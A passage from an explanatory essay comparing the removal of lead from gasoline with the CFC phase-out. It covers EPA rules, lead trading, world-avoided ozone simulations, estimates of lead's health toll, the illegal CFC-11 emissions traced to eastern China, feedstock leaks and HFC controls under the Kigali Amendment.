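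The companies lost by one vote. In the ruling, Wright said the EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses," and he based his argument on the wording of one section of the law. Another section, on national air quality standards, did require evidence of actual harm before the agency could act.

The judges also wrongly accepted that everyone has 10 to 40 micrograms of lead in their blood, even in places with almost no lead in the air. This was close to Kehoe's old claim that such levels were natural. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a recent review, cites an estimate of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre for preindustrial blood, hundreds of times lower. The majority's decision was still sound because it asked only whether gasoline added significantly to a total that was already too high. According to Kovarik, none of the lawyers knew about the dispute of the 1920s.

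### Blood lead falls with gasoline lead

Much better evidence came from a national health survey that took blood samples across the United States from February 1976 to February 1980. In June 1983 Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the average blood lead level had fallen 37 per cent, or 5.4 micrograms per decilitre, during those four years. The amount of lead in American gasoline fell 50 per cent over the same period, according to the Cry Wolf Project.

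Annest's team found that the decline remained after they adjusted for age, sex, race, income, region, season and how urban an area was. They found no sign that laboratory errors had produced it, and changes in paint or diet were unlikely to explain it. The correlation can't prove the cause by itself, but it was hard to reconcile with the industry's claim that lead in the air contributed almost nothing to people's exposure.

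Bridbord and Hanson credit their rule for the decline. But if the limits on refineries applied only from October 1979, new cars with catalytic converters must have caused most of it. The policy that led to the converters was meant to reduce smog, but it also served, in effect, as an experiment on lead that nobody had been able to arrange.

The phase-down also made further research possible. In the survey, nearly 80 per cent of young children had blood lead levels above 10 micrograms per decilitre, and 99.8 per cent had levels above 5. Researchers could hardly study the effects of lower levels when so few children had them. Bridbord and Hanson point out that scientists could identify the harm from those levels only after the phase-down had begun.

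Studies from other countries mostly show the same pattern. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, cite an earlier analysis of 17 studies on five continents in which the median correlation between blood lead and gasoline lead was 0.94. They added 38 more reports and found that blood lead had declined along with gasoline lead in every country they examined, though not always in step. In Mumbai, the lead in each litre fell by about half between 1985 and 1995, but blood lead hardly changed, because drivers were burning about twice as much gasoline and the total lead stayed roughly the same. Christchurch, New Zealand, fits the pattern less well, because blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while gasoline lead did not. Other sources of lead may have declined, or laboratory measurements may have become more accurate.

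### Reagan's officials change their minds

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead limits that was widely expected to weaken them. Small refineries were struggling to comply. Manufacturers of lead additives argued that the limits were pointless because leaded gasoline was already disappearing as old cars went off the road.

In October 1982 the EPA tightened the limits instead. The original rule had capped the average across all of a refinery's gasoline, including the unleaded, at 0.5 grams of lead per gallon. A refinery that made half its gasoline unleaded could therefore put 1 gram in each leaded gallon, and one that made three-quarters unleaded could put in 2 grams. The new rule allowed 1.1 grams in each leaded gallon, regardless of how much unleaded the refinery sold.

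Health officials and environmental groups had protested strongly, and the Centers for Disease Control had published new evidence of harm. More surprisingly, large refiners also opposed weaker limits. Loeb explains in *Leading the Charge* that refiners who had already paid for equipment to make unleaded fuel did not want competitors to avoid that expense. DuPont reasoned the same way about CFCs a few years later. The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), an advocacy group, says the lead industry also tried to reverse the phase-down in 1978 and 1985.

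The claim that lead would soon disappear by itself was too optimistic. In 1982 the EPA predicted that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988, but by early 1985 it had raised its forecast to 35.7 billion. EPA (1985) attributed the higher use to drivers who put leaded fuel in cars designed for unleaded. Drivers did this with 16 per cent of such cars. Leaded gasoline cost about 7 cents a gallon less at the pump, although the difference in production cost was probably under 2 cents.

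### What the 1985 analysis counted

In March 1985 the EPA announced that it would cut the limit from 1.1 grams per leaded gallon to 0.5 in July and 0.1 the following January. The case for doing so came from Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*. Their estimates for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars, were:

| Effect | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59, including fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths | 5,897 |
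| Less car maintenance and better fuel economy | 1,101 |
| Medical care and special teaching for children | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
| **Cost of refining** | **608** |

The benefits of the EPA's limit were almost 13 times the costs, but three-quarters of them depended on a new and uncertain link between lead and blood pressure. The EPA was still asking for more information about that link when it announced the limit. Without the blood pressure benefits, the total was still about three times the costs. The savings on mufflers, spark plugs and fuel would have paid for the rule even if lead had been harmless to people.

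Benefits to children make up a surprisingly small share of the total. Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, reported that the new limit would spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986. But the analysis counted only children whose blood lead would otherwise exceed 25 micrograms per decilitre, and for them it counted only the cost of medical treatment (about $900 a child) and extra teaching (about $2,600). It put no value on IQ points lost below that level, so the benefit to children was probably much larger.

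EPA (2018) describes a review of 15 of the agency's economic analyses, which together cost about $10 million to prepare. The study of lead in gasoline produced the largest gain in net benefits, $6.7 billion, by recommending stricter rules. The economists also found that a complete ban in 1988 would be worth its cost, but the agency held back because some older engines seemed to need a little lead to protect their valves. According to EPA (1996), leaded fuel made up only 0.6 per cent of gasoline sales in the year before the ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

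Refiners replaced about a third of the octane lost in the final lead cuts with other additives, including MTBE, and most of the rest by changing how they processed oil. MTBE reduced smog, but by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater. In *MTBE*, McGarity (2019) identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to check that a replacement would not be as dangerous, but only before it prohibited an additive. In the Ethyl case, the court noted that the 1973 rule only limited lead, so on a literal reading this requirement did not apply.

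### Trading lead rights

From late 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the rules allowed could sell the difference to another refinery. Suppose two refineries each have to remove 50 million grams. The first has modern equipment and can do it for 1 cent a gram, while the second would spend 4 cents. If each does its own share, the total cost is $2.5 million. If the first removes all 100 million grams, the cost is $1 million and the amount of lead in the country's gasoline is the same. The second refinery could then buy rights to 50 million grams from the first at 2 cents a gram, and both would be better off.

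Refiners used the system heavily. The rights they traded rose from about 7 per cent of all the lead used in the third quarter of 1983 to more than half in the second quarter of 1987. In 1985 they could save unused rights for the following two years, and they saved rights to 10.6 billion grams of lead, more than the EPA had expected. Newell and Rogers cite estimates that trading and saving each cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. The figure for trading is rough because the EPA never collected full data on prices.

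Loeb thinks the trading mattered more for politics than for efficiency. It gave small refineries a way to survive the stricter limits, and it let an administration that had promised less regulation present the new rules as a market.

The scheme also attracted participants nobody had planned for. A filling station that mixed alcohol into leaded gasoline lowered the lead in each gallon, and so earned rights it could sell. Alcohol, which Midgley had praised in 1921 before he settled on lead, returned to American gasoline partly for this reason. About 600 alcohol blenders were soon sending in reports, many of them full of errors, alongside some 250 ordinary refineries. Some participants invented production or sold rights that did not exist. After the EPA began audits, it proposed penalties of more than $54 million in 1987 alone.

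### Why the rest of the world took until 2021

The Soviet Union began removing lead from gasoline in the late 1960s, before Japan and the United States did. Europe had largely finished by 2000. Most poorer countries started much later. Many did not require catalytic converters, so they lacked the demand for unleaded fuel that this requirement had created in the United States.

Refining was another obstacle. In the United States, small refineries had the highest costs because they usually lacked equipment to replace the octane lead had supplied. A country that depended on one old refinery had the same problem and could not buy lead rights from a more modern competitor. Countries that imported their gasoline had an easier time, since they could order a different fuel. But lack of money does not explain every delay. Venezuela, a major oil producer, sold only leaded gasoline until 1999, and Kitman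 cites a report that 63 per cent of newborns there had blood lead above the level the US government considered safe.

As sales fell in America and Europe, Ethyl and the British company Octel, which made the additive, increased their marketing in poorer countries. Kitman reported in 2000 that some of these countries were using more lead per gallon than had been typical in the West. Both companies expected the product to disappear eventually and planned to sell it for as long as they could.

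Octel, the last major maker of the lead additive, also used bribes. It renamed itself Innospec in 2006, and in March 2010 it pleaded guilty in London to conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials to buy the additive. In Washington it also admitted bribing officials in Iraq. A London court sentenced four of its former executives in 2014. The bribes may well have prolonged the use of lead in those two countries, but they cannot account for the delay in a hundred other countries.

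The Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, which UNEP led, began its campaign in 2002. It brought governments together with oil companies, car makers and campaign groups, and aimed to end leaded gasoline worldwide by the end of 2008, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. It missed that date by more than twelve years, though most countries stopped much sooner:

| Date | Countries still selling leaded gasoline for cars |
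|---|---|
| 1970s | Nearly all |
| 2002 | 117 |
| 2011 | About six |
| 2017 | Three: Algeria, Iraq and Yemen |
| After July 2021 | None |

Angrand and colleagues give UNEP and the World Health Organization "enormous credit" for this. Some of the change would probably have come anyway, because poorer countries import many used cars from richer ones, and a growing share of those cars had catalytic converters. But American experience suggests that waiting for the cars to change would have taken a long time, especially where leaded fuel was cheaper.

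Afghanistan, Myanmar and North Korea were also among the last users, and stopped by 2016. Most of the final six were at war or largely isolated, which made it hard for an outside campaign to reach them. Algeria was the last to stop, although it was neither at war nor isolated and had plenty of oil.

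## How much harm was prevented, and how much came first?

By the time Algeria sold its last leaded gasoline, the fuel had released more than nine million tonnes of lead worldwide, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. Researchers can't measure the damage that the CFC phase-out prevented, because it never happened. They estimate it with world-avoided studies, which model what would have happened if a harmful practice had continued.

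### A world that kept using CFCs

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3 per cent a year. The model linked chemistry, sunlight and winds, so ozone loss could cool the stratosphere and change how air moved through it, which in turn affected the ozone.

The simulated world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Severe ozone loss at the poles lasted all year. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes. The lower stratosphere over the tropics kept its ozone until about 2053, then lost nearly all of it within five years because it had become cold enough for the surface reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Richard Stolarski had not expected this tropical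 collapse, though he was a co-author of the study and had worked out the chlorine cycle in 1973.

In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) added plants to a similar simulation. Strong ultraviolet light damages plants, which then take less carbon dioxide out of the air. Without the treaty, plants and soils in the simulation held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the last two decades of this century, enough to warm the planet by another 0.5 to 1°C. The range is wide because the team tried different assumptions about how badly ultraviolet light stunts growth. CFCs also trap heat, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming by 2100 at 2.5°C.

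### Would CFC use really have kept growing?

Young's team also assumed that production would grow by about 3 per cent a year, E&E News reported. At that rate, production in 2065 would be about twelve times what it was in 1980.

This is a plausible forecast of demand. In 1986 DuPont expected CFC sales to keep growing. Poorer countries had used only a small share of the world's CFCs, and many of their people have since bought refrigerators and air conditioners.

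The simulation is much less plausible as a forecast of what people would have done, because nobody in it reacts to anything. In the real world, American shoppers gave up spray cans before any law required it, and British and American scientists would have found the ozone hole whether or not diplomats were working on a treaty. A society that had lost a sixth of its ozone by 2020 would very probably have banned CFCs by then. Young told Advanced Science News, in *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, that he hoped people would never have let things go that far.

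The simulations are therefore good evidence of how dangerous CFCs were, but they overstate what the treaty achieved. It would be fairer to compare the real world with one in which governments signed the treaty ten or twenty years later. Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021) quotes Young and colleagues suggesting that ozone models be used to study delayed or diluted policies. A delay could still have done serious harm, because CFCs stay in the air for so long that much of what factories released before a ban in 2020 would still have been destroying ozone in the 2060s.

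### Skin cancers avoided

The EPA's model estimates how much more ultraviolet light would have reached the ground through a thinner ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol, and how many more people would have become ill as a result. EPA (2020) gives totals for the treaty in its current form, while UCAR, an American atmospheric research organisation, gives them for the original 1987 version. Both compare the treaty with a world without controls, and both cover only people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100.

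| Avoided in the United States | 1987 treaty | Treaty as later strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancers | 223 million | 443 million |
| Skin cancer deaths | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |
| Cataracts | 30 million | 63 million |

More than half of the avoided deaths thus depend on the later revisions.

Most of these people have not been born yet, and the totals depend on the no-controls scenario, in which ultraviolet light triples by 2080. One of the researchers said in CTV News' *International treaty signed in 1987 to save ozone layer has prevented millions* that the health calculations "start to break down" after that, because nobody has lived in such conditions. People would presumably spend less time in the sun, and doctors may get better at treating skin cancer. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol and Human Health* (2015) gives an older and more cautious estimate, that the treaty will have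 prevented at least 100 million skin cancers by the end of the century. That figure isn't limited to Americans, yet it is less than a quarter of the EPA's. The two estimates cover different periods, since the EPA's seems to include illness after 2100 in people born before then, but the gap also shows how much the totals depend on the modellers' choices.

Ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by a few per cent when DuPont gave up CFCs, and the extra ultraviolet light must have caused some cancers, many of them decades later. But this ozone loss was much smaller than the two-thirds lost in the simulation, and much smaller than what the world would have lost by acting twenty years later.

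### What lead cost Americans

With lead, researchers have to reconstruct harm that people actually suffered. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost to it. They worked in three steps:

1. They took blood lead levels from national surveys of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016.
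2. No national measurements exist for earlier years, so they worked out how blood lead had followed gasoline lead from 1976 to 1993, and used that relationship to estimate children's levels back to 1940.
3. They converted blood lead into lost IQ points with results from earlier studies of children in several countries.

Americans lost 824 million IQ points to lead in total, an average of 2.6 per person. Those born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, averaging 5.9 points each. More than 170 million people had had over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as young children, the level that called for medical follow-up in 2015. Only about 10 million had had over 25 micrograms, and in its 1985 analysis the EPA had counted benefits only for children above that level. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five averaged 20.8 micrograms, compared with 14.9 for white children.

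The second step is the weakest because it assumes that a given amount of leaded gasoline affected children in 1950 as it did in 1980. By 1980, lead from decades of exhaust had built up in city soil, where children picked it up on their hands, so the method may overstate exposure in the early years. It may also miss children exposed to lead paint or lead pipes in old houses. The third step relies on studies that, like Herbert Needleman's, had to adjust for family income and other differences between children. An error in that adjustment could make the estimated harm too high or too low. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that studies using natural experiments, such as a change in the law that altered children's exposure, tend to find larger effects on cognition than ordinary comparisons do.

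The 824 million points also include losses from paint, pipes and other sources. McFarland and colleagues don't separate these from the losses caused by gasoline, but one of their equations predicts that without lead in gasoline, about 13 per cent of children would still have had more than 5 micrograms. Practically all children born in the late 1960s did. Gasoline therefore seems to have caused most of the elevated levels, although if lead from other sources was declining in the same years, the equation wrongly attributes some of that decline to gasoline.

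The same researchers later applied their reconstruction to mental illness and attributed 151 million cases of mental disorder to lead, according to UVA Today's *Generation X Is in the Bullseye for Lead Exposure* (2025). The number of people affected is smaller, because one person can have several disorders. The researchers also estimated a shift in the nation's personality towards more neuroticism and less conscientiousness, according to Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024). They took the link between childhood lead and later symptoms from studies that had followed people into adulthood, then applied it to the whole population as if it were entirely causal. Poverty makes both lead exposure and mental illness more likely, so if the original studies did not fully adjust for it, 151 million is too high.

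### Deaths around the world

In 2023 Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated that lead killed about 5.5 million adults through heart disease and strokes in 2019, around 30 per cent of all deaths from those causes. This was far higher than any previous estimate. The standard one at the time, from the Global Burden of Disease study, was about 0.85 million.

Most of the difference comes from which of lead's effects on the heart each estimate counted. The older estimate counted deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana used a model that also included other routes, according to The Hospitalist. The main weakness of their estimate is that many countries have never measured their people's blood lead, as MDedge's *Lead exposure still global health burden* notes, so it relies on guesses about exposure where exposure is probably highest.

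The estimate of 5.5 million deaths also depends on a link between lead and heart deaths that comes from comparing people who differ in many other ways. Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* looked for natural experiments that could check the link and found only two. One used American stock-car races, where drivers burned leaded fuel until 2007. Near the tracks, average blood lead in children was higher by perhaps 0.1 micrograms per decilitre, and deaths from heart disease among older people were higher by 37 per 100,000, from a base of about 1,845. Scaled up to 5 micrograms, a typical level in poorer countries, that would double the death rate, whereas Larsen and Sánchez-Triana had assumed an increase of about 50 per cent. Multiplying a small effect by fifty is risky, and the think tank had to guess at the 0.1. Still, the result gives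 no reason to think that 5.5 million is too high, and the think tank called that figure "big, but not implausible."

A newer study by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which also produces the Global Burden of Disease estimates, falls in between. It attributes 3.5 million cardiovascular deaths in 2023 to lead, roughly four times the earlier figure. According to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*, the researchers used records of more than 42,000 American adults to relate deaths to lead in bone, which reflects lifetime exposure better than lead in blood does. People with 10 micrograms of lead per gram of bone had a 16 per cent higher risk of dying of cardiovascular disease than people with preindustrial levels would have had, and at 25 micrograms the risk was 41 per cent higher. These percentages may not hold in India or Egypt,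 where diets, smoking and medical care differ. The World Health Organization has nonetheless adopted a similar total, more than 3.5 million deaths a year, in *Countries move to accelerate action against lead poisoning* (2026).

None of these death tolls is for leaded gasoline alone. According to Air Quality News, past gasoline use accounts for much of the long-term health burden from lead. This is plausible because most people who die of heart disease today grew up when cars burned leaded fuel.

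Larsen and Sánchez-Triana also found that children under five lost 765 million IQ points in 2019. The deaths can be partly blamed on ending leaded gasoline late, but most of these lost IQ points probably can't. Hardly any country sold leaded gasoline to drivers during these children's lives, so most of them never breathed its exhaust. They got their lead from sources such as battery recycling, cookware and contaminated food, and from old gasoline lead in the soil.

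If lead is as deadly as the newer studies indicate, UNEP's estimate that ending leaded gasoline prevents 1.2 million deaths a year may be too low. The number of people the fuel killed before 2021 would also be higher.

### What delay costs

A simple formula shows why a long delay does disproportionate damage when use is growing. Suppose people use an amount U of a harmful product in the year of the first warning, that use grows at a rate g, and that it stops L years later. After t years, yearly use has reached Ue^(gt). Adding this up from the warning to the end gives:

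Total use after the warning = U(e^(gL) − 1)/g

Dividing by U expresses the result in years' worth of initial use:

| Delay | No growth | 3% growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 years | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| 22 years | 22 | 31 | 40 |
| 50 years | 50 | 116 | 224 |

Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and roughly fifty between the doctors' objections to leaded gasoline and the EPA's first limits. If use grew by 5 per cent a year, the second delay would be almost four times as long as the first but would allow twelve times as much use. The final years matter most because use is highest then, so stopping in year 49 instead of year 50 would avoid about twelve years' worth of use at the initial rate.

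Actual use did not grow steadily. American gasoline consumption rose tenfold in about half a century, or nearly 5 per cent a year, but leaded gasoline grew much faster at first. The drop in spray-can sales after 1974 held CFC use down for years, so 13 years' worth is probably a better estimate for CFCs than 18. The dates also make both corrections look earlier than they were, because the 1987 treaty and the 1973 limits only began the cuts.

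The formula measures use rather than harm, and the two products differ in how harm grows with use. Over Antarctica, the rate of ozone loss rises more than proportionally with chlorine, so each extra tonne of CFCs can do more damage than the one before. In Newman's simulation, the tropics seemed safe until they crossed a threshold in the 2050s. The first few micrograms of lead in a child's blood, by contrast, lower IQ more per microgram than later ones do. An early cut in CFCs therefore prevented the worst of the damage, whereas halving a child's lead exposure prevented less than half of the IQ loss.

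For lead, one can also estimate the harm caused by delay without the formula. Clair Patterson published his challenge to Robert Kehoe in 1965. About 41 million of the Americans alive in 2015 were born in the next ten years, and by McFarland and colleagues' averages they lost roughly 240 million IQ points, well over a quarter of the total national loss. Some of that came from paint and pipes, and no government could have removed lead from gasoline overnight, but a phase-out that began in 1966 would have spared those children much of it.

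### Stopping a harm and repairing it

Ending the cause of a harm does not undo the damage already done. But the ozone layer can largely recover on its own, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone from oxygen. As the chlorine declines, ozone returns over decades.

Lead pollution lasts longer in some places than in others. In the surface water of the North Atlantic, lead concentrations have fallen from more than 150 picomoles per kilogram in the 1970s to between 20 and 40. But according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, the lead in soil will stay there for centuries, and wind keeps lifting it back into the air. Lead from past gasoline use still makes up 30 to 40 per cent of the lead in London's airborne particles.

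Lead also stays in the human body. It moves from the blood into the bones after about 38 days, and ageing bones can release it again. The average amount in people's bones worldwide peaked around 2001, long after the United States and Japan had begun their phase-outs. Chelation, a treatment with drugs that bind lead so that the body can excrete it, may reverse some of the damage to the heart, but the loss of cognitive ability largely persists.

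The lead phase-out still prevented a great deal of harm. If the 61 million Americans born from 2001 to 2015 had lost as much on average as those born in the late 1960s, they would have lost about 360 million IQ points. In fact, most of them had very little lead in their blood. But governments restricted CFCs before most of the possible damage was done, while the first limits on lead came when American use was already near its peak. In the 1970s and 1980s, at least half of the world's people had blood lead levels that would call for action today. McFarland and colleagues expect living Americans' total loss from lead to fall from 824 million IQ points in 2015 to 709 million in 2030, mainly because the people affected are dying.

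## Is the correction complete, and will it last?

Neither correction is finished. Chemical plants still leak ozone-depleting substances, small aircraft still burn leaded gasoline, and hundreds of millions of children have too much lead in their blood. The ozone layer has started to recover, but scientists track remaining emissions partly through a monitoring network that is now shrinking.

### The ozone holes of 2025 and 2026

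The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). At its worst, on 29 September, about 37 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average maximum of 50 million tons between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was one of the largest on record, averaging 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October. On its biggest day it was about 90 per cent as large as the record hole of September 2000.

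Chlorine declines far too slowly to explain such a difference between two years, so most of it must come from the weather. Large waves in the lower atmosphere normally travel upwards and break up the ring of winds around Antarctica. Amy Butler, a research scientist at NOAA, explains that these waves were especially weak in August and September 2026. The strongest winds therefore stayed further from the pole, leaving a larger area cold enough for the clouds that release chlorine. The hole was wide but shallower than the worst ones of ten or twenty years ago.

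Weak atmospheric waves can thin the ozone in the north as well. Over much of the northern hemisphere, ozone in 2025 was up to 30 Dobson units below its 1998–2008 average. Steinbrecht (2026) attributes this to weak waves the previous winter, which carried less ozone towards the pole and allowed a strong, cold Arctic vortex to form.

A single good or bad year reveals little about the recovery. Suzanne Paulson of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* that the hole was healing more slowly than scientists had predicted and that "we haven't really seen major improvements." The trend in the gases is clearer. According to the WMO, the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the hole appeared.

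### Is less chlorine causing the recovery?

If weather can change the hole this much, it might also produce an apparent recovery. Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues tested this possibility in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Nature, March 2025), using a method climate researchers had developed to separate human influence from natural variation.

The team used computer models to work out how ozone should change in each month and at each altitude as ozone-depleting substances decline, and how much ozone varies by chance. They then looked for the expected pattern in satellite measurements that began in 2005. By 2018 the match was close enough for them to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the decline in these substances was the main cause of the recovery.

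A pattern across altitudes and months is better evidence than a single number such as the size of the ozone hole. A warm spring can shrink the hole, but it is unlikely to add ozone at just the altitudes and in the months where the models show an effect from reduced chlorine. If the real atmosphere naturally varies more than the models do, 95 per cent confidence is too high.

Hannah Kessenich and colleagues at the University of Otago had reached a gloomier conclusion in 2023, finding that October ozone in the core of the hole had fallen by 26 per cent since 2004. Critics objected that the study left out 2019, when a sudden warming kept the hole very small. Smoke from Australian bushfires and a huge underwater eruption near Tonga had also disturbed the stratosphere towards the end of the record.

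The two findings can be reconciled. By October, chlorine has destroyed nearly all the ozone in the core of the hole. Somewhat less chlorine can still do this, but more slowly, so the early stages of recovery should show up mainly in September, as a hole that takes longer to form. Paul Newman says the hole has been forming later in recent years. The 2025 hole was small but didn't fit this trend, because ozone loss began fairly early that August.

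### The return of CFC-11

The 2022 assessment's estimate that the Antarctic ozone layer will recover by about 2066 assumes that countries keep to the treaty. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in Nature that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, eight years after the worldwide deadline for ending production. The amount in the air was still falling, but since 2012 only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent.

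The cause could have been innocent. Old insulating foam in buildings and refrigerators still releases CFC-11, and a change in winds can alter how quickly the gas reaches the altitude where sunlight destroys it. But old foam would have had to start leaking much faster for no obvious reason. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north. At a station in Hawaii, high levels of CFC-11 appeared alongside other industrial gases, which pointed to eastern Asia.

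Within two months, the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The campaign group named 18 companies in ten provinces.

In 2019, Matt Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used two stations downwind of China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which recorded short spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air blew in. By running weather models backwards, the team estimated where that air had been and how much of the gas it had picked up on the way. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly because of increases in Shandong and Hebei provinces.

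The Chinese government stepped up inspections and enforcement. In 2021 Montzka's group reported that global emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their level before the rise. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had dropped too. The damage to the ozone layer should be small because the production ended fairly quickly, although some of the gas is still trapped in foam and will leak out over decades.

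### What the episode shows about verification

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors of its own. Each country reports its own production and trade, and nothing in those reports indicated the new CFC-11. Scientists discovered it while measuring the air for research.

Scientists needed about six years to notice the extra CFC-11 emissions. The atmosphere then held more than five million tonnes of the gas, so the extra emissions added only about 0.2 per cent to it each year. A change that small can be detected only after it has accumulated, and only if the instruments stay accurate to a fraction of a per cent for years. Someone who cheats on a smaller scale or for a shorter time may never be caught this way.

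Air measurements narrowed the search to two provinces but could not have identified a factory, so people had to visit or telephone companies to find the users. Eastern China accounted for only around half of the global increase, and nobody located the rest because large parts of the world, including most of Africa and South America, had no station close enough to detect it.

Still, emissions fell within about a year of the first report. One plausible reason is that China had little to gain from protecting the trade. Its government had accepted the ban, the foam makers were mostly small, and legal substitutes were available. The episode is therefore good evidence that exposing illegal production works when a government is willing to stop it, but weaker evidence about legal emissions.

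### Legal leaks

Governments exempted feedstock from the treaty's limits because they expected well-run plants to lose only about 0.5 per cent of what they made and feedstock use to decline. According to Reimann and colleagues, plants typically lose 3.6 per cent, and feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. As a result, losses are now roughly 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 per cent had escaped.

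Two separate methods support the figure of 3.6 per cent. One adds up estimated losses at each stage: 2.5 per cent during production, 0.5 per cent during distribution and 0.6 per cent when a plant converts the gas into its final product. The other divides total emissions, calculated from air measurements, by the production that countries report, and gives 2 to 4 per cent.

Carbon tetrachloride, once the main ingredient for CFCs, does the most damage. After governments phased out its other uses in 2010, tens of thousands of tonnes still entered the air each year, far more than a 0.5 per cent loss could explain. Scientists have since raised their estimate of the loss to 4.3 per cent. Demand for carbon tetrachloride is growing because companies use it to make hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which are replacing the HFCs that replaced CFCs. Electric cars also contribute a little, because a plastic in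 their batteries is made from another ozone-depleting gas, HCFC-142b.

Reimann and colleagues calculated when chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the mid-latitudes would return to their 1980 level:

| Feedstock losses from 2024 onwards | Year of return |
|---|---|
| None | 2065 |
| 0.5 per cent | 2066 |
| Current rates | 2073 (range 2072 to 2077) |

These dates are for the gases that destroy ozone. Ozone itself should recover sooner outside the polar regions, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

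The seven-year delay depends on guesses about industrial demand decades from now. The team assumed that use of most growing feedstocks would rise only until 2034. If every feedstock followed its trend of the past decade until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years. Use could also grow less than the team assumed, particularly if demand for HFOs levels off, but even their most favourable case gives a six-year delay.

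A seven-year delay is small compared with the collapse that the treaty prevented, and most of it is avoidable. Cutting losses to 0.5 per cent would save only one year less than eliminating them, and industry was already claiming in the 1990s that good plants achieved this. Governments would not have to ban any product, but IISD reports that they postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting in Nairobi.

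### Substitutes that warm the planet

HFC-134a, which replaced a CFC in car air conditioners, traps more than a thousand times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. CFCs trap even more, so the switch helped the climate, but demand for cooling was growing fast enough to offset much of that gain.

Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, rich countries have to cut their use of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80 per cent, and a smaller group that includes India has until 2047 to reach 85 per cent. The amendment should prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022 estimate that the International Ozone Commission cites.

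allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 members had ratified its Kigali Amendment on HFCs by November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) says that nearly all of them met their first targets, and that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. That is only one year of decline, but the amendment is further along than any comparable agreement on carbon dioxide, and it reuses the schedules, fund and trade rules that worked for CFCs.

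HFC-23 is an exception to this pattern. Few people want it, but it forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a feedstock for non-stick coatings and other plastics. It is among the most powerful greenhouse gases known. The amendment requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable, which usually means burning it at high temperature.

China and India, two large producers of HCFC-22, had announced controls on HFC-23 before the amendment took effect. If the controls had worked as reported, global emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Kieran Stanley and colleagues found in 2020 that emissions had instead risen to a record of nearly 16,000 tonnes in 2018. HFC-23 caused an estimated 15 per cent of the warming effect of all HFCs in 2019, according to *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a briefing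 from the environmental policy group IGSD.

The gap between reported and measured emissions remained unresolved when governments met in Kigali in November 2026. In their decision, they encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked the treaty's scientists for more analysis.

The HFC-23 gap has thus gone unexplained for longer than the whole CFC-11 episode lasted. This may be because CFC-11 was a product, with sellers and customers whom investigators could call, while HFC-23 is a waste gas. A plant that turns off its incinerator saves money without selling anything, and only a measurement at the plant or close downwind would reveal it. Some of the gap could also come from production that countries don't report properly, or from unidentified sources.

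### What governments decided in Kigali

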